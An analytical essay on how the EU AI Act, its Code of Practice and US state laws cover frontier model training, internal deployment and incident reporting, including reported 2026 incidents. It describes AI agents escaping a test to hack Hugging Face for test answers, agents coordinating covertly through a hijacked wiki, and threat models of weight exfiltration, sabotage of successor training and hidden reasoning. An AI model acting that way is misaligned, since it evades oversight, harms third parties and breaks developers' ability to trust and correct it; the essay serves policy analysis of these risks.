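*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) next requires signatories to confirm their safety framework within four weeks of the notice, and in any case no later than two weeks before the sale. A framework is confirmed when the company's own managers have approved it. In the example, the deadline is 15 March, two weeks into pre-training. If the company had made its estimate the day before the run, it could have waited until 11 April, six weeks into training. A developer that already sells a systemic-risk model should have a framework from the start, so the late deadline matters mainly for newcomers.

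During training, the company must keep assessing the model's risks. It runs lighter tests, which can be automatic, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework, such as after every tenfold increase in compute or before the model first gets internet access. If a result is worrying, the company must look more closely or begin a full risk assessment.

The company must carry out a full assessment before the sale. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and repeats the process. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests, so in the example they should start by about 4 August. Pre-training ended on 9 June, and by August the company will have spent most of its budget for the model.

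The Model Report is due by the day of the sale. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith file it up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any changes that affect risk more widely, but can leave out the detailed test results. Customers could then use the model for three weeks before officials see those results.

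| Date | What the company must do | Stage of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission | Planning |
| 1 March | Begin lighter tests at its chosen trigger points | Pre-training starts |
| 15 March | Confirm its safety framework | Two weeks into pre-training |
| 22 March | Give the AI Office the framework | Three weeks into pre-training |
| 1 September | Finish the full risk assessment and file the Model Report | First sale in the EU |
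| 22 September | File the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one | Three weeks on the market |
| 1 March 2028 | Update the Model Report, if the model has changed and is still among the company's most capable | Six months on the market |

The company has no routine filings due between 22 March and 1 September. It does nearly all of the training in those five months, and the AI Office learns about it only if the company volunteers information, updates its framework, has a serious incident or receives a request from officials.

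### How developers set their own limits

The Code's most demanding promise is in Measure 4.2. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Development includes training, so if a test during a training run showed that the risk was unacceptable, the company would have to fix the problem before continuing the run.

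The rest of the measure gives less guidance on training. A company whose model fails must take appropriate steps before it proceeds, and the Code lists three: restrict the model's availability on the market or withhold it, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. The Code doesn't mention pausing a run or returning to an earlier version of the model, although a company might need to do either to keep its promise. The promise also covers risks that the company can foresee becoming unacceptable soon. This could matter a lot in training, where a model's scores on dangerous tasks may rise steadily.

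But the company decides what is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it divides each risk into tiers, defined by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge a model and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what the model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. The Code sets no numbers for the tiers or the margin.

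Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, show how much this freedom matters. Halfway through pre-training, each gives its model the same 100 virology problems, of the kind a person would have to solve to make a dangerous virus. Both models solve 60.

Alder considers the risk unacceptable at a score of 70 or higher and keeps a margin of 15 points, so it acts at 55. It has to interrupt its plans, and decides to remove detailed material on pathogens from the rest of the training run. Birch set its limit at 90 with a margin of 10, so it acts at 80. It continues training, finishes with a score of 78 and sells the model. Both companies have followed their frameworks, but only Birch's model can help an amateur with most of the problems.

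If Alder's repair takes three months, Birch also gets to market three months earlier. A company that expects this has a reason to choose a lenient limit when it writes its framework, and it can revise the limit later. If Birch had scored 82, it could have raised its limit to 95, recorded the reason in a changelog and sent the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Code doesn't require the office to approve the change.

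Birch's position is less secure than this suggests. Its framework must be state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and Birch must justify its limit of 90 in writing. The AI Office receives both companies' frameworks without redactions, so officials who know that Alder stops at 55 can ask Birch why it considers 78 safe, which a rival or a journalist usually couldn't do. Following the Code doesn't prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still find that Birch had failed to reduce a systemic risk.

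These checks depend on officials being willing to say that a limit is too high. To do that, they would need their own view of how many of the 100 problems a model may safely solve, and there is no agreed answer. Without one, the AI Office can more easily hold Alder to the strict limit it promised than make Birch adopt a stricter limit than it promised.

### What officials learn about the next model

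Although the Model Report comes late for the model it describes, it may give officials early notice of the next one. A signatory has to include its plans for the next six months: the techniques and assets it will use to develop the model further, whether other AI models will help, and how more advanced models may differ in their abilities and tendencies. In the example, the report of 1 September covers the period to March 2028. If the company starts pre-training a successor in January, officials will have had about four months to ask about it.

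In the framework, the company also estimates, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Birch might write that it expects a score above 90 in the following spring. Officials could then ask what safeguards would be ready by then, while the company could still build them into training.

Measure 7.2 requires a company that decides to proceed to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. For example, if the argument relies on the model being unable to work unsupervised for more than a day, the company must state that assumption. It must then update the report if further training allows the model to work unsupervised for a week. The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it.

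Under Measure 7.5, the company reports developments that could change the risk from AI more widely. These include newly discovered scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance and the data or computing power that goes into it) that suggest new ways to make models more capable. The company also reports designs that use much less computing power and methods for spreading a training run across many sites. A regulator who learns of a design that needs much less computing power will know that more companies may soon be able to build dangerous models, and that a compute threshold may miss some of them.

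Another example in the Code is a model's reasoning becoming less legible. Many models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, and developers read these steps for signs of deception. A company might find that its model solves problems faster if it reasons in a private shorthand. Its staff could then miss a plan to copy the model's weights to an outside server. If the company reports the change, the AI Office can ask what will replace the lost check before other developers adopt the same method.

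This information is valuable, and few other rules call for it. But the descriptions of future training need only be "high-level", and signatories file them on the understanding that plans may change. A company could report that it will use "more reinforcement learning", a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, without saying which behaviour it will reward. American law could limit the reports further, because signatories may redact whatever their own country's national security laws require them to. If the US government classified a new training method, the AI Office might not learn of it.

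### Security during training

Commitment 6 affects training more directly. Signatories must protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them, and this includes the unfinished versions saved during a training run. These can be worth stealing because a thief with enough computers could finish the training and leave out the safety work.

The company has to say which attackers it intends to keep out. They must include outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good hacking tools, but no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, which under the Code can include AI models. The company therefore has to guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights or sabotage the training of another model.

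The company keeps a register of every place where it stores the model's weights, encrypts the weights, limits which staff can access them and runs models in isolated environments. It also checks training data for signs of tampering. It may use other methods if they achieve the same ends, and it can phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable.

These duties constrain how a company trains a model but let it decide what to train. They could still prevent a catastrophe if they keep Birch's virology model from being stolen, because Birch can't enforce its safeguards on a stolen copy.

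The security duty is weakest against state intelligence services, which have far more than €1 million to spend and which the Code covers only by implication, as "other expected threat actors". The duty also ends for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. That exception is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free, but each release of powerful open weights reduces the number of models that companies must protect.

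### Whether the Act applies before a sale

A company could object to all these duties by arguing that in April 2027 it is only doing research and has no obligations to the EU yet. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Commission, however, considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and that the maker of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks from then on.

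Article 52 of the Act requires a company to give notice once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, and the Act's preamble explains that companies can know this before training ends. This duty would make little sense if the Act never applied before a sale. Lexis+, a legal research service, describes the Act's scope during development as uncertain, but cites a Commission paper which accepts that some duties relate to this stage, including giving notice, documenting training and tests, and reducing risks at their source.

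The two positions are consistent if the company eventually sells the model. It would then have to show that it had assessed the risks during training, and a company with no record of any tests would be in breach from the first day of sale. Until then, the Commission would struggle to enforce the duty against a company that disputed it. If the company never sells the model, the exemption matters much more. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even such models may fall under the Act. Whether they do is disputed and depends on how the company uses them internally.

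### The power to know, to object and to stop

Whether these duties constrain training depends on what officials can do with the information they receive. Their powers to obtain it are fairly strong. They learn of a large training run near its start, receive the framework soon afterwards and can ask for more information. The company must keep records of its key decisions on risk and of the model's design in case officials request them. The European Commission also encourages developers to stay in close informal contact with the AI Office during training.

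The office needs staff to use this power. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. In their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also complained that nobody at the office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for enforcement. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler, which may help.

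The threshold could leave this staff with less time for each model. The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. If 200 models qualified, 36 evaluators would have fewer than ten person-weeks a year for each model, even before subtracting holidays and training. The drafters asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies with less advanced models to leave the class. Either change would give officials more time to read the few notices about the most dangerous runs.

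The AI Office has less power to object, because a company doesn't need its approval to begin a run, adopt a framework or launch a model. Officials can tell a company during training that its limit seems too lenient, and the company may listen to avoid trouble at launch. But the Commission presents this early contact partly as a way to get models onto the market on time, so officials will probably help companies fix their paperwork more often than they ask them to delay a run.

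A possible objection can still change training if the company takes it seriously beforehand. In the previous section's example, removing pathogen material would cost a company $100 million, against a few million for a filter on the finished model. Suppose the Commission might reject the filter at launch. To keep selling in Europe, the company would then have to retrain the model for $1 billion and lose another $500 million in European sales during the three months this takes. The total of $1.5 billion is less than the $2 billion it would cost to leave Europe, so the company would retrain. Removing the material before the run is therefore worthwhile if the chance of rejection is above about 7% ($100 million ÷ $1.5 billion).

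So a modest but credible threat could affect training without any official intervening in it. The Code makes the threat less credible because it lists both filtering training data and filtering answers as examples of acceptable safeguards, and a company will normally choose the cheaper one. A developer that publishes its weights has less choice. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attack on the model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the answer filter. For such a developer, removing the material from the training data may be the only safeguard on the list that works. European rules on training should therefore affect open models most, if their developers comply.

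The power to stop a run is the weakest of the three. The guidelines list no enforcement power that would let the Commission halt training. The Next Web reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which would let officials find a problem in time to fix it. But a company that refused to fix it could still finish the run in California and sell the model outside Europe.

The Commission also doesn't require companies to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible or the necessary information about the training data is missing or too burdensome to recover. Companies must disclose and justify such cases. This rule is sensible for old models, many of which developers will soon retire, but it also shows how important it is to influence a training run before it starts.

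Companies would have to supply most of the proof that a foreign rule had changed, delayed or stopped a training run. Anyone can see that a model launched late in Europe, but outsiders can't see that its mix of training data changed. The explanation would be in a Model Report or a framework's changelog, and the public may see only summaries of these. A company that had dropped its pathogen data to satisfy EU regulators might also prefer to present the decision as voluntary.

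Timing makes an early effect less likely. The European Commission promised signatories that, in the first year, it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith rather than as a breach of the Code. Companies therefore faced no immediate threat of fines when they planned runs that began before the summer of 2026, although they knew that enforcement was coming. Models that developers began planning after the information requests of August 2026 offer a better test. The most convincing evidence would be a company lowering a limit in its framework after officials questioned it, then changing a training run to stay below the new limit.

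## Whether the rules cover models used only inside the developer

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, and can keep some models for its own staff permanently. California's law explicitly mentions internal use, but the AI Act doesn't, so lawyers have to rely on definitions written for products to work out whether the Act's duties apply.

### What a model can do before anyone buys it

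*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Internal models are often more capable than public ones and have fewer restrictions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how both differences mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such work. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Andrš, OpenAI's later technical report found that a model meant only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

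Developers also use their models to build better ones. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, improved Google's data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini. In 2025 OpenAI said it could have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Pistillo still considered full automation of AI research infeasible when he wrote, but models have improved quickly since.

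Stix and colleagues described two ways this could end very badly. In one, a model with a hidden fault passes it on to its successor. To be useful in research, the model needs permission to change code, and perhaps the successor's training data or the software that monitors it. Suppose the model has learned to favor good test scores over honesty. When its developers ask it to clean the training data, it could remove the examples that teach honesty. The successor would have the same fault and be better at hiding it, so it would be more likely to gain control of the company's computers unnoticed.

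The other danger is that a few executives could misuse even a model that works properly. If research sped up in secret, they could control thousands of copies of a model that hacks better than any person, and no government would know it existed. They could use the copies to take over a country's communications or weapons before its courts and voters had a chance to object.

A company could develop several generations of models before selling any of them. Suppose it would need a year to develop a new model without help from AI, but its latest internal model doubles the speed of research, so the next one takes six months. If each new model doubles the speed again, the following two take three months and six weeks respectively. After ten and a half months, the company has built three more generations, and it may not have sold any of those or the model it started with. A regulator who relies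 on filings made at the time of sale would then know only about an older model.

This acceleration is far from certain. If each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation takes six months and the process never speeds up. In general, if research becomes s times faster with each generation and the work grows g times larger, the time per generation is multiplied by g/s, so it shrinks only if s is greater than g. Computing power is another limit. If half of the original year goes on experiments that AI can't speed up, no generation can take less than six months. But the hidden fault in the earlier example can spread without any acceleration, through a single new generation that the company could train before selling anything.

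### Four routes into the AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act defines what the law covers. Pistillo finds four phrases in it that might include internal use. For example, a Californian company might give its researchers in Dublin access to an unreleased coding agent.

The EU AI Act could most naturally cover internal models through its rules on "putting into service". The Act applies to any provider, including a foreign one, that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines the phrase to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The provider decides the intended purpose, which can be internal research, and the definition of an AI system doesn't depend on who uses it. EU product law has long worked in a similar way. For example, a factory that builds a metal press for its own workers must make it safe, even if it never sells one. The main uncertainty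 is whether a system running in Oregon is used in the Union when a researcher in Dublin types instructions to it.

Pistillo next considers whether internal use could count as "placing on the market", which requires a supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo cites the European Commission's guide to product rules, which describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation that counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On this reading, the company places the agent on the market when it lets its Dublin staff use it for work. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. This reading would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, although the Act treats them as separate events.

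The Act also applies to deployers located in the EU. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The definition doesn't exclude a company that uses its own system, and it applies regardless of where the system was developed. The company's Dublin office could therefore be a deployer once its staff start using the agent.

The last route covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose the agent runs only in California and discovers a faster way to train models. The company sends the results to researchers in Dublin, who apply them. The Act counts content, recommendations and decisions among a system's outputs, so the research results could qualify even though nobody in Dublin uses the agent.

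Only some of these routes trigger the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk. The Act's rules for AI systems and their deployers mainly concern banned practices and high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. Writing training code isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to model providers and depend on the model being placed on the market. If the company were covered only as a deployer, or only because its research results reached Dublin, it might have almost no obligations under the Act.

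### The objections

The main objection to coverage also depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, while a system adds the interface and tools that people need to use it. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. A company could argue that its Dublin researchers had put a system into service, but that the model inside it had never reached the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

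Pistillo answers that a model is of little use for research until the company builds it into a system. Under *Recital 97* of the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. If the agent in Dublin is in service, the full duties would therefore apply to the model inside it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act could then cover an internal system with a weak, specialised model while exempting one with the most powerful model in the world.

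The recital's next sentence weakens this answer. It exempts a provider's own model from the model duties if the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The company will say its coding agent fits this description exactly. But the following sentence says systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do.

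The two sentences are hard to reconcile. A regulator would probably treat the second as an exception to the first, since it comes later and gives a reason for stricter treatment. A systemic-risk model that sorts a company's invoices would then be covered, even though an ordinary model doing the same work would be exempt. The company would reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a model is on the market, so the second sentence adds nothing for models that aren't. The regulator's reading gives the word "always" more meaning and better fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules. But a recital can only help courts interpret a law's articles, not add duties to them, and Article 2 still doesn't mention putting models into service.

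Law firms have tended to advise clients that internal use is outside the Act. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers the question with "Generally, no", provided the use isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the Commission's examples of placing on the market, which include using a model for an internal process that is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

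Much then depends on what counts as "essential". A model that checks whether Europeans are asking a chatbot for help with a weapon is probably essential to the chatbot. A model that designs next year's chatbot is a harder case, because the company could keep selling the current one without it. The Commission might argue that the company couldn't provide the new chatbot without the model that designed it. That argument would grow stronger as AI did more of the research.

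Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models, including their output, if the provider developed them and put them into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption the most interesting open question. It can't cover a general model that also drafts emails or serves customers. But a company might train a model only to do AI research, and that model could be its most dangerous.

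The Act doesn't define scientific research, though its preamble distinguishes such research from research aimed at products. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes trials of a manufacturing process in a full-scale plant. He suggests that training a model with a deliberate fault, so that researchers can study it safely, would count as scientific research. Work to fix weaknesses in a product or make better use of a company's chips would count as product research. Most of what an automated researcher does at a frontier developer would then fall outside the exemption.

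The company could object to the comparison with chemicals, because a very large project can still be scientific. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is one example. Scientific research has a broad meaning in the EU's data protection law, which includes technological development and privately funded work. The purpose of research can also change after it is done. If the company used a model to explore a new learning method as pure science, then used that method to train its next product six months later, it is unclear whether the exemption would still apply. Officials might not know about the first project when they examined the second.

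Article 2(6) leaves a further gap because it refers to systems "or" models. A company could build a system purely for scientific experiments around a general-purpose model that it also uses for other work. Pistillo thinks the system might be exempt even though the model isn't.

**Work before deployment.** Article 2(8) exempts work that people do on a model before it goes on the market or into service, unlike Article 2(6), which concerns a model that does research itself. Pistillo argues that the Article 2(8) exemption is consistent with covering internal deployment, because it would end when the company put the system into service for its own staff.

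It is hard to decide when testing ends. Five engineers who try the agent on old code for a week are testing it, but 2,000 engineers who use it every day to build the next model are relying on it, whatever the company calls the arrangement. In cases between these, a company could describe months of real use as an extended test. The Commission could prevent this by naming signs that testing has ended, such as the agent's work going into a training run without a person redoing it.

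### Three cases

The routes and objections lead to different answers depending on where the model is used and what the company does with it.

| Where the company uses the model | Most promising route | Main obstacle | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By staff in California only | Output used in the EU, if results reach Europe | No supply or use of the model in the EU | Probably not |
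| By staff in a European office too | Own use in the EU | The exemptions for internal processes and research | Arguable |
| In a product already on sale in the EU | Placing on the market | Very little | Yes |

If only staff in California use the model, the company hasn't supplied it in the EU and has no deployer there. The EU AI Act might apply if the company shares the model's results with a European office, but the systemic-risk duties probably would not. One could also argue that a product sold in Europe contains the model's output if the model wrote the product's code. That would bring almost every internal coding tool in the world under the Act, and a court would probably hesitate to accept it.

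The Commission's stronger argument would be that the model is essential to a service that Europeans use. This would work best for a model that monitors European accounts or keeps the service running, and is weak for a model that only does research. If the company later sold the model in the EU, the Code's duties would also cover its development. The Model Report would then have to describe how the company had used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so officials would learn about the internal research only after it had happened.

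Once the company's researchers in Dublin use the same model, the company is using a system in the EU, and its office there is arguably a deployer. If the Commission accepts that this puts the system into service, then under the preamble the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The company would invoke the exemption for purely internal processes, the Commission would rely on the sentence about systemic-risk models, and either side could win.

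Even if the Commission won, the company could avoid the duties by denying its European staff access to the model. If 5% of its researchers worked in the EU and the model made every researcher 50% more productive, this would reduce the company's total research by about 1.7%, or roughly six days' work a year. If compliance would delay its use of the model by more than that, the company would do better to deny them access. The danger would remain, since the other 95% of researchers could still use the model to build its successor. Europe might also lose research jobs.

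**An unreleased model in a product on sale.** Suppose the company sells a chatbot in the EU and, without announcing it, uses a new model to answer the hardest questions. Even if the company calls the model unreleased, it has built its own model into a system that it supplies to Europeans, which the recital treats as placing the model on the market. Weil, which generally considers internal use exempt, agrees that such a model is on the market even if the company doesn't distribute it separately. The company would need a risk assessment and, if it had signed the Code, a Model Report.

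A model that helps write the chatbot's code isn't part of the chatbot in the same way. A company could therefore use its best model to improve all its products without putting it in any of them, and remain closer to the California case. A company would also use a model this way to automate AI R&D, so the Act is clearest about a use that has little to do with the feedback loop.

### What American states wrote down

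California's SB 53, passed in 2025, explicitly covers models used inside the developer. The leading American developers work in California, so the state can regulate what they do in their own offices. According to Pistillo, the law requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must publish a framework explaining how they do this, including how they address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

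The law also requires them to send catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). For internal use, they file a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. If the company in the earlier example used its agent internally for six months before a sale, California could receive two summaries before the AI Office received a Model Report.

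The public can read the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office must also limit access to staff who have a specific need to see them. These limits protect trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but they also prevent rivals, outside researchers and foreign regulators from using the summaries to check what a developer says elsewhere.

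New York agreed to changes to its RAISE Act that brought it close to California's law and probably included California's duties on internal use. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to provide for assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from such assessments, and warn that the information is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". All three states also require reports of critical safety incidents and define these incidents in the same way.

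| State law | Does it name internal use? | What the developer must do | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Publish its approach to internal risks; file regular summaries of any assessment | Everyone can read the framework; only emergency-services staff with a need can read the summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably, in the amended text | Probably much the same as in California | State officials, with limits on disclosure likely |
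| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently | Provide information from assessments of internal use | State officials, with limits on sharing |

A clear duty can still produce little information. California requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that assesses its models carefully has more to disclose than one that barely looks. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law without a minimum standard for assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them badly. Suppose one company has 20 specialists spend a month looking for signs that its coding agent sabotages research, and they find two. Another company has its staff fill in a questionnaire and finds none. The second company's summary will look better, although its model may be more dangerous.

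Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements and regular reports. They cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which argues that periodic reports remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch. They also want states to share internal assessments with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. California's emergency officials are used to wildfires and earthquakes, and may not recognise a worrying result in a two-page summary of an AI experiment.

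The same information could help the AI Office. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign authorities that have signed a confidentiality agreement. European officials could pass on what they learn from Model Reports, but the American restrictions might prevent the states from sharing information in return. If California could share its summaries, the EU would learn about models its own law may not cover, and could ask informed questions about the products those models helped to build.

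Penalties are the weak point of California's law. It caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The EU can impose fines many times larger, but its authority over internal use depends on disputed readings of Article 2 of the AI Act.

### Proposals to change the research exemption

The break-in at Hugging Face made this legal question political. MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the EU should update the AI Act to cover models still in testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wanted the Commission to explain quickly how it interpreted Article 2(8). He said the Act would have to change if the exemption covered a model that escaped from a test and attacked other people's computers.

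The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This interpretation goes further than many companies' lawyers would accept. It would allow officials to act without new legislation, but a company planning a training run can't tell from it which internal uses create legal duties. Lagodinsky replied that the Commission's answer didn't provide enough legal certainty. The question was still open on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU's investigation of the two companies.

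Lagodinsky's demand depends on how the Commission reads the exemption, which the EU does not appear to have formally amended since. The EU had just finished another reform of the Act, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It dates from 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. When the Commission proposed that reform, it promised to prioritise guidance on both research exemptions. Its examples were medicines and medical devices, where researchers wanted to know how much freedom they had.

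The strongest argument for an amendment is that a model can be dangerous before it is sold. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability". A model that can break into a hospital's computers has that ability as soon as its training ends, and it may have fewer safeguards inside the company than it will in public. The present rule can also give a developer a reason to delay a launch, because the developer can use a dangerous model for research in the meantime and put off its clearest duties. An amendment could remove this advantage by applying the duties to systemic-risk models from their first substantial internal use.

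Some people who want strict enforcement think the existing text is enough. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The exemption already excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on a real company looks like real-world conditions even if nobody planned it. This argument is good for escapes but much weaker for an agent that stays inside the company and quietly trains a faulty successor, because that agent never leaves the environment its developer chose.

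Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, took the harsher view that the Act is inadequate for frontier models. He told MLex that the AI Office could at most impose fines and couldn't restrict a model's sale. Article 93 does allow the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, but Scannell's doubt is more persuasive for internal models, since withdrawing a model from a market it never entered would have no effect.

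Researchers have reason to worry about a narrower exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already applies to much more research than scientists realise, and that common ways of publishing research can trigger it. A university team that shares a model with its paper might face legal duties it has no staff to handle. If the EU simply deleted Article 2(8), the team could face those duties while still running experiments.

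A narrow amendment could avoid most of this harm. It could keep the exemption for everyone except developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a scale few universities can afford. It could also require a regular summary of risks from internal use, as California does, without requiring approval before each experiment. This would take a few people's time at a large developer. If the reasoning about market access is right, such a company should readily accept this duty, because leaving Europe would cost it far more.

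The amendment would still need a connection to Europe when all the internal use is in California. The EU could require any developer that supplies a systemic-risk model in the EU to report on its internal models too. That would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wherever their researchers work. It would also give the US government a new reason to complain that Europe was regulating American laboratories, and a developer with no European sales could ignore it.

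Liability law is another possible way to cover internal models. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate over who should pay when an AI system causes harm during testing. Benifei discussed the gap left by the EU's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages for harm from AI. A new liability law could let a hospital sue the developer of an unreleased model that attacked its computers. This would give developers a financial reason to contain internal models better. But a lawsuit requires a victim who can prove what happened, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what the company could pay.

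## How the incidents of 2026 tested the duty to report

If developers have to report incidents, officials may learn about models they would otherwise never hear of, including some still being tested. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had intruded on other organisations' computers. How much the AI Office learned, and when, depended on what the companies had noticed and what they thought the law required.

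### The duty and its deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

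According to a guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Hacking isn't on this list. If a model broke into a hospital's network and read patients' files, the provider would probably have to report it, because data protection law protects a fundamental right. If the model only copied the answers to a software test, the provider could argue that nothing on the list had happened.

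The Code of Practice partly closes this gap. In Commitment 9, signatories agree to file a first report by a deadline that depends on the type of harm, and one type is a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
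| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. As act legal explains, filing one doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. That should reduce delays, since a company's lawyers might otherwise spend the first few days debating whether to file.

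### Four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran their own code on dozens of servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and took a limited amount of private data.

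Hugging Face staff detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI three days later led to an investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts the discovery of the link on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role the next day. Foo (2026) reports that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them of their incidents before going public. If so, the AI Office heard from OpenAI by 21 July, well within the Code's five-day limit.

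This looks prompt only if measured from 20 July. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading it didn't understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

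Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It found that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic told the Commission before announcing this on 30 July. The company found the intrusions itself, but apparently searched for them only because of OpenAI's incident.

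In May, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message each other. They produced about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it.

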